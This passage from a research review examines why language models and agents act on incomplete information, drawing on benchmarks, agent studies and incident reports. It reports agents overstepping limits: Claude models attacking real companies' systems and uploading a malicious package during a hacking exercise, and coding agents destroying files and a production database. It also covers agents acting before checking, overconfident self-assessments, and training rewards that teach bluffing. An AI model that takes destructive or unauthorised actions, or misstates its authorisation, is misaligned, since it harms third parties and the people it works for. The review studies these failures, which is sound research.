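| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
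| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the scenarios are clear and the expected answers are correct. Llama 4 Scout, from the same family, scored lowest.

The typical mistake was too much caution. The two DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium made no errors when the correct answer was "unknown", but they missed 38% to 50% of the cases where the record justified "false". They often answered "unknown" even though the prompt specified that the record was complete on that point.

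The models showed the same caution when they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. Where the record justified a denial, five of the six models asked for more information in 21–46% of cases. An agent that behaved like this would bother people with questions it could answer from its records.

The models also sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the rule changed. In a three-turn conversation, Belardinelli and colleagues told the model first that the record was incomplete, then that it was complete, and finally that it was complete only for certain kinds of fact. If those kinds included the fact in question, the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" 97% of the time, Mistral Medium 33% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 4%.

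### What the caution implies

These results are evidence against a general tendency towards closed-world reasoning in language models. A model with that tendency would answer "false" whenever a fact was missing, so it would do well on the closed-world versions and badly on the open-world ones. Instead, the models were more accurate under the open-world rule (87–100%) than under the closed-world rule (69–100%).

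Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout were exceptions and made mistakes in both directions. In another part of the benchmark, the facts came from two sources, only one of which was complete for certain kinds of fact. When a fact was absent from an incomplete source, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly treated it as false 30% of the time. This is the same mistake as deleting the table after searching one repository. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Medium and Llama 4 Maverick never made this mistake.

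But the benchmark cannot show what models assume when nobody gives them a rule for missing facts. Every prompt explains how to treat such facts, offers "unknown" as a possible answer, and asks directly about a fact that the record lacks. Nobody told the agent that deleted the table whether the repository held every program, and nobody asked it whether the table had other readers, with "unknown" as a possible answer.

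A model could therefore score 100% on ClosureBench and still treat a search of one repository as complete. Conversely, a model that misapplies the local rule by answering "unknown" too often might do well in practice, because it would check further. Giving models the same facts without any rule could show how they treat missing information by default.

The choice of models and the format also limit the results. Belardinelli and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They generated the scenarios from templates, and the models never used a tool or acted on a real system, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent would do in the middle of a long task.

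### Giving models the human tasks

None of the tests above uses the tasks from the lawsuit, fault-tree or withheld-number experiments on people, so the models' error rates are not directly comparable with the human ones. Those tasks would be fairly easy to adapt for models. For example, a model could estimate the average of six numbers after seeing four of them, and Enke's formula would convert its answer into a neglect score.

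The fault tree might be more informative because its instructions don't specify what is missing. A researcher could show a model the full diagram in one conversation and a shortened one in another, then measure how much of the removed branches' share moved to "all other problems".

The original materials would be a poor choice for such a test. The experiments are famous, so a model's training text may well include the papers, with the correct answers and a discussion of the typical mistake. A model that gave the correct average might be repeating a published result. New numbers would help with the averaging task, but a model might still recognise the set-up. The fault-tree test would be harder to recognise if its diagram covered a problem other than a car that won't start.

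## Agents that act on what they have not checked

ClosureBench asks models directly about facts that are missing from the record. An agent about to issue a refund or delete a file gets no such question, so it has to decide for itself what to look up first. Agents often skip that step, sometimes even when the missing fact has come up.

### Acting before the facts are in

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) measured how often agents act before obtaining the facts they need. In one example, an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge should first confirm that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and find its amount. Looking up a different charge does not count, even if the amounts match. A conventional program checked each run's log for the facts the agent had obtained before acting, so the scores do not depend on a model's judgment.

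The test covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. A harness is the software that carries out the model's tool calls and returns the results. In 131 of the tasks, the agent had to take exactly one action. In the runs where it acted, it did so before it had all the required facts 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and harness. Agents that waited until they had all the required facts were right 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, and 83% of the time in the tenth.

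In tasks where the right outcome was to do nothing, agents also stopped before finishing the necessary investigation in 22% to 63% of runs.

An agent that acts before checking can still be right. Lin and colleagues count a refund as unsupported even if the charge really was a duplicate, and the agents never saw the list of required facts. Some of the skipped checks may not have been worth making. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts "near misses", in which an agent makes a change without a required look-up but the task still comes out right, so checking only the outcome would not reveal the omission. For a plain agent, near misses made up 25% of the changes in successful runs in one set of tasks and 48% in another.

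Lin and colleagues also made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 tasks and ran three of the models again. The agents acted less often than before, but still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the record. The agents therefore seem more likely to have failed to allow for a gap they knew about than to have never thought of the record, although the logs do not show that they noticed it was missing before they acted.

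The three models acted much less often when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks, down from 23, 20 and 23, although the claim should, if anything, have made acting seem safer. Perhaps mentioning the record made its absence harder to overlook, much as rating the other side's arguments helped people who had read only one side of a lawsuit notice what they were missing. A general warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect.

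### Facts never obtained and facts not used

In the "incomplete" failures that Jiang and colleagues identified, the agent never obtained the fact it needed. In some, the agent found a relevant note or document and guessed what it contained instead of reading it. In others, it used only the tools it already knew, like the agent that deleted a payment card from only one app. That agent's mistake resembles that of the person who knew of only one Philadelphia and assumed there were no others.

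The counts of incomplete and overlooked failures are imprecise. Only 30 runs came from AppWorld, and 11 of them were classed as incomplete, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 classified each AppWorld run by picking one main cause from a list of seven, and a different judge might have classified some runs differently.

A script sorted the ALFWorld runs by simple rules that fit the two categories poorly. It counted a fact as never obtained if the object the agent needed never came into view, even if the agent had assumed nothing and had searched cupboard after cupboard until it ran out of steps. It counted a fact as seen but not used if the agent picked up the right object and never delivered it, though the agent may simply have left the job unfinished. The AppWorld figures are therefore more reliable, and they suggest that unobtained and unused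 facts cause failures about equally often.

### Looking before each change

Jiang and colleagues designed ACCORD to deal with both problems. In AppWorld it works like this:

1. The main agent proposes an action that would change something, such as sending money.
2. A second agent pauses the action and reads the task and everything that has happened so far.
3. The second agent looks up whatever is missing or ambiguous, using calls that can read data but not change it.
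4. If it finds no conflict, the action goes ahead. If it finds one, it blocks the action and adds the evidence to the main agent's context, and the main agent proposes again.

In one example, the main agent is about to text a friend some film titles from the user's notes. The second agent looks up the friend's message and finds that he asked for films by David Fincher. It then opens the note, confirms that Fincher directed the chosen films, and approves the text.

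The main agent also gets two short instructions at the start, one to explore the environment before acting and the other to inspect actual content instead of guessing. Jiang and colleagues tested these separately, which helps show where the improvement comes from. The table shows the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed.

| Version | Normal tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 63.7% | 42.0% |
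| Self-critique before each change | 60.1% | 40.1% |
| Instruction to explore first | 61.9% | not tested |
| Instruction to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both instructions and the second agent | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The full method raised the score on the harder tasks by 20.6 points. The two instructions alone added 18.4 of those points, and the second agent added only 2.2, or about nine of the 417 tasks. On the normal tasks, the second agent added 6.0 of the 14.3 points gained. Jiang and colleagues describe the second agent as the core of the method and the instructions as support, a description that fits the normal tasks better than the harder ones.

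Self-critique lowered the score. The model reviewed and revised each proposed action without looking anything up, so it could not learn facts missing from its context. It often made a wrong assumption about the environment and then rejected actions because of it. Self-critique also lowered the success rate in ALFWorld, from 70.6% to 62.4%, while ACCORD raised it to 78.0%.

Timing seems to matter too. An agent told only to explore first did slightly worse than the plain agent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an early survey comes before the agent knows what it will do, so it can miss the relevant fact or bury it under many later steps. The second agent knows which action it has to check.

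Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, had less room to improve. It rose from 73.4% to 84.2% on the harder tasks and from 88.1% to 92.3% on the normal ones. ACCORD also requires more look-ups. By the tenth change in a normal task, GPT-5-mini had made about 40 with it and 24 without it.

ACCORD prompts an agent to look further, but the second agent's instructions tell it to approve an action if it cannot determine whether the action is correct. This weakness would matter in the deleted-table example. If the second agent had access to only one repository, it would find no program that reads the table and no other sign of trouble, and would probably approve the deletion on that basis.

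### What a wrong action reveals about beliefs

An agent's log may show that it deleted a table, but this does not prove that the agent believed the table was unused. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference between action and belief. In its simple setting, the model gpt-oss-20b moved around a small text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step, so it was never missing information.

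The model still made wrong moves. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, it tried to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An observer who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model lacked information about the wall.

To study all 3,194 moves, Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs with probes, small classifiers that they trained to predict facts about the grid from the model's internal activity. They estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it chose. The belief–action gap is then

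gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move made,

where both expectations use the estimated beliefs. A gap of zero means that no other move looked better on what the model appeared to know.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. After reasoning, its moves fitted the estimated beliefs better. This improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid, because the probes located the model less precisely after it had reasoned.

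These averages depend on shaky estimates of value. The value model predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards; random guessing among four directions would get 25%. Some of the gap may be measurement error, and some of the drop after reasoning may come from the value model's better fit. A probe can also find information that a model holds but never uses. The three wall cases are easier to interpret, but Okcu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

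Lin and colleagues found a similar split in more realistic tasks. They gave three of their model and harness combinations the single-action tasks as questions about whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. All three answered at least 95% correctly. When they had to investigate and act for themselves on the same tasks, they succeeded at most 52% of the time. Part of this difference is that finding facts is harder than judging a case that someone else has laid out. But their accuracy on the questions makes it unlikely that the agents acted early because they could not tell a justified action from an unjustified one.

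### Confidence before and during a task

An agent that allowed for what it had not yet seen would be cautious about its chances at the start of a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are this cautious, using 100 difficult programming tasks. Before each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run or change it.

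Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of success averaged 99%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. Agents were still overconfident when they reviewed the completed code. Their estimates averaged 77% for Gemini, 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5, while the true success rates were 22%, 35% and 27%.

The reviewers had more information than the agents that judged in advance, but were no better at telling successes from failures. This can be measured by the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. For the agents that judged in advance, the probability was 62% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 53% for Gemini. For the reviewers, it was 58%, 55% and 51%. Each difference could be due to chance, but the reviewers scored lower with all three models.

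The task of adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser suggests why. Beforehand, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was that it could not know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without an outside reference. After seeing the finished code, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82% because the logic looked sound, but the code failed. Kahneman says a coherent story raises people's confidence in the same way.

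Newer models are overconfident too. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks from the task description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the overestimates rose to 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their estimates for these tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

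Confidence becomes more informative late in a task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares agents' confidence at the final step with their average over the first 70% of the run. Confidence rose by 15 points in runs that ended correctly and fell by 6 points in runs that did not. By the final step, however, an agent may already have taken the action that a warning was meant to prevent.

An agent may be overconfident at the start because it neglects hidden facts, or because it knows the task contains surprises but overrates its ability to deal with them. Separating these explanations would require varying how much is hidden while keeping the task equally difficult, which none of these studies did.

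### Lost files and a deleted database

Incidents on real systems are more vivid than test scores and can show how an unchecked assumption does damage. But people report them because they went badly, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such assumptions cause damage. The near misses suggest that many do no harm.

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. Gupta described the result in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, published under the name anuraag2601. The command to create the folder apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, and only the last survived.

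The agent never checked whether the folder existed, though a single directory listing would have shown this. It is less clear whether the command returned an error message that the agent overlooked, or returned nothing, so that the agent couldn't see the failure. Slashdot quotes the agent's later explanation that the command "likely failed silently", but that is the model's guess about its own run. The AI Incident Database links to what is purportedly the full session log.

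In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev described, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a loss that began with a literal closed-world assumption. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that sets up cloud servers and databases and lists what it has created in a "state file". That file was still on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems, so it acted as if they did not exist and began building everything again.

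Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent Claude Code to delete only the duplicates. He also gave it an archive from the old computer to compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live systems. It then used Terraform to destroy everything the file listed, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This deleted a course platform with two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data a day later.

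Fortune traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That explains the duplicates, but the destruction came later, after the agent had handled the file that listed the live systems. The agent therefore seems more likely to have overlooked the information than to have lacked it. Grigorev quotes too little of the agent's reasoning to show whether it considered what the old file contained. He blames himself for letting it run destructive commands, and mentions that Claude had advised against combining the two projects.

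### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides a much more detailed record. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The search does not establish a failure rate, because few of those runs would have offered the same opportunity.

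Claude Mythos 5 saw plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run to fresh copies of the model, without the surrounding context, and asked whether the result came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the run, the model had clearly read only about 1% of the results as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest.

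The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies answered a direct question, and they had not read the instructions saying that there was no internet access. Those instructions were a good reason to doubt the first few signs that the environment was real, but not to keep explaining such signs away for well over a thousand actions.

Stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. When the model was about to commit to the upload, Anthropic added signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route. This is a belief–action gap with much more at stake than in a grid, and the model's context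 wasn't missing anything relevant.

An unnamed research model checked whether the internet was real, but misread the results and concluded that it was in a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. Pressure to finish the task seems to have played a part. When the instructions in another replay let the model end a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding that its assigned target had shut down.

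Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to WYSIATI in the strict sense. It recognised that it had found a real company's website, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. It had not established whether anyone had authorised the attack. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model raised questions of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of runs.

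The agent could reason about permission once someone brought it up. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted it and whether that covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it had none. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the site from about 69% to 23%, while further proof that the company was real made no difference. Mentioning permission changed the agent's behaviour, as a reminder of the withheld numbers did for many of Enke's participants.

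The models' beliefs remain uncertain. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to Claude's belief that its targets were simulated. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation because it rested on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. The later analysis is also limited, because answers to follow-up questions changed with the wording, other models graded much of the output, and tests of internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, and has given the independent evaluator METR access to the transcripts for a separate investigation.

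## Whether language models learned the bias from human text

An agent that attacks a website without asking who authorised it resembles a student who judges a lawsuit without thinking about what the other side would argue. The resemblance could come from the human writing that models learn from, from training that rewards guesses, or from the way models process text. All three explanations could be partly true, but they imply different ways to reduce the error.

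### Inheritance from human writing

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and people wrote much of that text while judging from partial information. A columnist who has heard one side of a dispute rarely adds a paragraph on what the other side might say. A model that predicts such columns well has learned to draw confident conclusions from a few facts. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may pick up human reasoning shortcuts this way, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) describes this as likely.

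Human writing also leaves a great deal out because people tend to write about what is unusual and skip what is obvious. This tendency, called reporting bias, makes frequencies in text differ from frequencies in the world. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) notes that news stories mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) traces the tendency to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational rule that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

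Mentions of absence are especially rare in text. Nobody captions a photo of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots", to use an example from *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* by Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026). They searched several collections of image captions for negative words and checked samples by hand. In LAION, a very large collection from the web, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions used a negation to describe the picture, while 3.2% contain the word "black".

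Models trained on such captions were poor at choosing a true statement about what an object in a photo was *not*. More data of the same kind and larger models did not solve the problem. Captions written by language models also left such information out, so later models trained on them may have the same gap.

However, a person who doesn't mention parrots is following a sensible habit of communication, not making an error of judgment. The resulting reporting bias could leave a model with a poor grasp of absences even if no writer had ever shown WYSIATI.

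The evidence from models trained only on text is more mixed. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models such as GPT-2 exaggerate reporting bias, but in this study very large models overcame some of it. Colour may be an easy case, because people do write that bananas are yellow, while pretraining text is much less likely to mention one company's invoicing job.

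*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes a pattern similar to the human inference "if it were true, I would have heard". Impossible events almost never appear in text, and models correctly assign them low probability. But writers also leave out many likely events because they are dull, so models are worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones than at recognising impossible ones. People who learn about something only through language can have the same difficulty. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect how little sighted people mention those colours.

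If language models inherit the bias mainly from human text, a model trained on text whose writers acknowledge what they do not know should make the error less often, even with the same architecture and rewards.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of models' hallucination to how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Optimising models for such tests teaches them to bluff, as exams teach students to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

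In a talk on the same work, Vempala proposed deducting points for wrong answers while still giving zero for expressing uncertainty. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost three, a guess with probability *p* of being right would score *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

The argument also applies to agents. Suppose a test checks only whether the agent finished the task. An agent scores zero if it stops to ask whether anything else reads a table, but gets full marks if it deletes the table and happens to be right. Training on such tests would teach agents to skip checks. The resulting errors would mostly be uncorrected errors, in which an agent has noted a gap in what it knows and goes ahead anyway.

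Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining causes errors even when the training text contains no false statements. The main idea is to turn the model into a judge of what is true:

1. Make a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible errors.
2. Count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.
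3. Suppose the model accepts a share *x* of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so together they make up more than *x* of what the model produces.
4. Errors are only half of the test set, so accepting them adds just *x*/2 to the judge's error rate. The model thus produces errors at about twice the rate at which it misjudges them.

The full result also covers valid statements that the judge rejects:

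error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*,

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. Both corrections are usually small after pretraining. Misjudgments are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

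So a model can produce confident falsehoods without having been trained on any. But the proof applies to facts that the model failed to learn, not directly to facts missing from its context.

If incentives are the main cause, changing the scoring should change the error, even when the pretraining text and the architecture stay the same.

### Nothing to attend to

Most language models are Transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. As a Transformer processes each word, it assigns weights to the words in its context and combines their representations according to those weights. In the standard version, the weights add up to 1, so all of the attention goes to text that is present and a missing line cannot receive any.

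To notice that something is missing, a model has to compare the text with what it expects to be there. Fu and colleagues offered this explanation for AbsenceBench, where models did better when a marker showed where each line was missing. The explanation fits best when a model never considers a fact, because nothing in the context then points to what is missing.

Architecture does not make such errors inevitable, because a model can learn from training what a document usually contains. For example, training on thousands of invoices can teach it that a total usually appears at the bottom. In the rerun, Claude 4 Sonnet, which was released after the models in the original test, found nearly every missing line.

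If architecture is the main cause, the error should appear in Transformers regardless of what text they learn from or how developers reward them. Marking gaps in the input should reduce the error, and a design that does not rely on attention might also reduce it.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on where models' biases come from. The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on two sets of instruction data, which consist of requests with example answers. Developers had previously trained OLMo on one of these sets, Tulu-2, and T5 on the other, Flan. The researchers trained each pairing three times with different random seeds (numbers that determine chance details such as the order of the examples), which gave them 12 models.

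They then tested every model for 32 biases. Each test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question, only one of which contains a trigger for the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model's answer shifted toward the human bias, and zero means the trigger had no consistent effect.

Models' bias scores were more similar when they shared pretraining than when they shared instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data were not the main source of the bias. Itzhak and colleagues measured this similarity with the silhouette score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when models are closer to their own group than to the other group. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Six models that other developers had trained from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Even 0.104 is low, so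 the groups overlapped a great deal.

The table gives average scores for three of the biases. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and its scores here are for logically valid arguments.

| Pretrained model and instruction data | Belief bias | Availability | Survivorship bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
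| T5, Flan | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The pattern is clearest for belief bias. Before instruction training, OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero (0.04 and −0.03). Afterward, OLMo's scores were negative and T5's were positive with either set of instructions. Instruction training therefore brought out the tendencies, but their direction depended on the pretrained model.

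### Why "from pretraining" does not mean "from people"

OLMo learned from human text, but its score for belief bias runs in the opposite direction to the human tendency, so pretraining did not give it the same bias that humans have.

The two pretrained models differ in architecture and size as well as in training text. They also learned from different tasks, with OLMo predicting the next word and T5 filling in blanks. Any of these differences could explain why each model kept its own pattern of biases, so the result is as compatible with the architecture explanation as with inheritance. Itzhak and colleagues leave the mechanism open and list how the training text was chosen, filtered and split up among the possible factors.

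The experiment also does not test the incentives explanation, because both sets of instruction data consist of answers to imitate, with no score that a model could raise by guessing. Other work suggests that later training can change a model's biases considerably. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which biases of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction training introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked.

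The models are also weak by current standards. They answered only about half of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where random guessing would score about 25%. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and used only a fraction of the Flan data. Leading models in late 2026 are far more capable and go through much longer post-training, which could override more of what they learned in pretraining.

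### What the bias tests cover

For availability, one of the 32 biases, the average gap in the table is 0.12 between OLMo and T5 and 0.05 between the two sets of instructions. This fits the general finding, but OLMo's scores with Tulu-2 alone ranged from 0.10 to 0.29 depending on the random seed.

The availability test from Malberg and colleagues also has little to do with memory. The model must estimate how probable an outcome is, and one version of the question mentions a recent example. This measures how a sentence in the context affects the estimate, while a test of availability in the original sense would measure what the model recalls from training. A recent example can also be real evidence, so raising the estimate is not always a mistake.

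The 32 biases do not include neglect of missing information. The closest is survivorship bias, drawing conclusions from successes while overlooking failures. Suppose 93% of successful shops offer a loyalty card, and so do 92% of failed ones. One version of the test gives both figures, and the other gives only the first. The model rates how important the card is for telling successful shops from failed ones, and a higher rating when the second figure is missing counts as bias.

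This is close to Enke's experiment with withheld numbers, but the score is hard to interpret. People who see both figures know that the card is useless, but those who see only one can't tell. It would therefore be sensible to rate the card's importance as 1 out of 7 after seeing both figures and a neutral 4 after seeing one. The benchmark's usual formula would still give those ratings a bias score of (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75.

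A score of zero is no more informative, because a model that ignores the second figure even when it is given will answer both versions alike and appear unbiased. This may be why Malberg and colleagues found higher scores in larger Llama models: 0.82 with 405 billion parameters, 0.39 with 8 billion and 0.12 with 1 billion. It may also be why the 12 models in the swapping experiment scored so close to zero on survivorship bias that there is no clear pattern to trace to a source.

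In CogBias, Huang and colleagues list availability in their classification of biases but state that their benchmark does not cover it. For the group of biases that includes availability, they measured whether the order of two options changed a model's choice. It did in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B.

A second experiment in CogBias did mention ease of recall. Huang and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions, both noting that vivid or recent events are easier to remember. One set was meant to encourage reliance on ease of recall, although it also said that such events feel more frequent than they are. The other set warned against this reliance. Using a model's internal activity, simple classifiers identified which set it had received with 98% accuracy. This result shows that the two wordings affect the model differently, but not whether a model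 judges frequency by what it can recall.

### Frequency in text as ease of recall

How often something appears in the training text is a better counterpart of ease of recall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to school dropout prevention in rural areas. An automated service checked 8,913 references against library databases, and each was given a quality score from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and on topic. Smith and colleagues could not see the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic as a stand-in for how often it appears there.

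In 37 of the 38 models, quality was higher for topics with more published works. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained about 60% of the variation:

quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19),

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.58 for climate change, with 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for rural dropout prevention, with 32.

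Fame also affected which references the models gave within a topic. The correct references from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, while those from the 405-billion version had 806. Of the nine political science references that a very small Llama model gave, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. This resembles how the people who heard a list of names mostly remembered the famous ones.

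The comparison goes no further, because Smith and colleagues measured only what the models recalled, not how common the models judged anything to be. To test whether recall biases such judgments, one could ask a model which of two topics has more publications and see whether its wrong answers favor the topic on which it recalls more.

People also recall things for reasons other than frequency, such as vividness or personal experience, and they often notice when recall fails. The models produced 98% of the requested references, many of them invented. This is only weak evidence that they could not detect failed recall, because the prompt required ten references and prohibited commentary.

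Another difference is reporting bias, meaning that text does not mention events in proportion to how often they happen. A model could reproduce exactly how often its training text mentions plane crashes and motorcycle crashes, and its estimates of how often they happen could still be wrong.

The study is observational, and topics with more publications may differ from rare ones in other ways. One of the researchers co-founded the service that graded the references, although the service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings. Still, the pattern suggests that agents may consider common kinds of hidden state, such as a second code repository, but miss unusual ones, such as a spreadsheet that reads the table once a year. Nobody seems to have tested this.

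### How the explanations fare

Models found gaps more easily when the gaps were marked, which favors architecture as the source of the bias. Answers were scored the same way with and without markers, so rewards for guessing don't explain the improvement. The idea that models learned the bias from human text doesn't obviously predict it either. But a marker would help almost any reader find a gap, so the result is only limited evidence for architecture.

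None of the three explanations accounts well for the excessive caution on ClosureBench. Models that had learned a human habit of treating the record as complete should not have favored "unknown", and neither should models that always guess. The attention explanation gives no reason to expect a bias toward "unknown".

Incentives can explain the caution if they depend on the format. Developers know that models invent answers, and may have trained them to say "unknown" when a question looks like a test of missing information. They may not have similarly rewarded agents for pausing during a task. This would fit the agents that judged proposed actions well but did much worse when they had to investigate and act themselves. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks tested different models.

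Architecture cannot explain why some agents acted after failing to get a decisive record, because the failed call was in their context and they could attend to it. Incentives explain this better, and they fit Anthropic's replay in which a model always stopped once it could end a broken task without penalty. The replay changed the instructions rather than the training, so it shows only that models respond to pressure to finish.

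If physicians reviewing clinical notes find omissions as easily as additions and models do not, the cause is probably specific to models. If physicians also struggle with omissions, that would be consistent with models having learned the bias from human text, but would not prove it. Pigeons also have trouble learning from absences, and they can't have learned this from text. People, pigeons and models may share the weakness because an absence gives any learner less information.

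Incentives therefore look like the best explanation when an agent has evidence that it is missing a fact and acts anyway. When the missing fact never comes up, the evidence does not show whether inheritance from human text or architecture is the better explanation.

### An experiment to separate them

The cleanest test would train models from scratch on matched texts. Researchers could invent a set of schools and write three versions of their records, all with the same facts about who teaches whom:

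- **Plain:** the records list the known teachers and nothing else.
- **Gaps stated:** the records add sentences such as "Nobody noted whether she has other teachers."
- **Padded:** the records add equally long sentences about something irrelevant, to show whether extra text alone makes a difference.

Half of the models trained on each version would then go through post-training that gives zero for a wrong answer, and the other half through post-training that takes points off for one. The researchers would repeat the whole experiment with an architecture that does not use attention.

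The final test should come from a different field, such as deleting database tables, and should not mention missing information. At each step the model could act, check further or ask, with a small penalty for checking. The test should measure the model's actions, because a model trained on the second version might learn to write "nobody noted whether" and delete the table anyway.

| Main cause | Change that should reduce the error most |
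|---|---|
| Inheritance | Training text that states its gaps |
| Incentives | Points off for wrong answers |
| Architecture | A design without attention |

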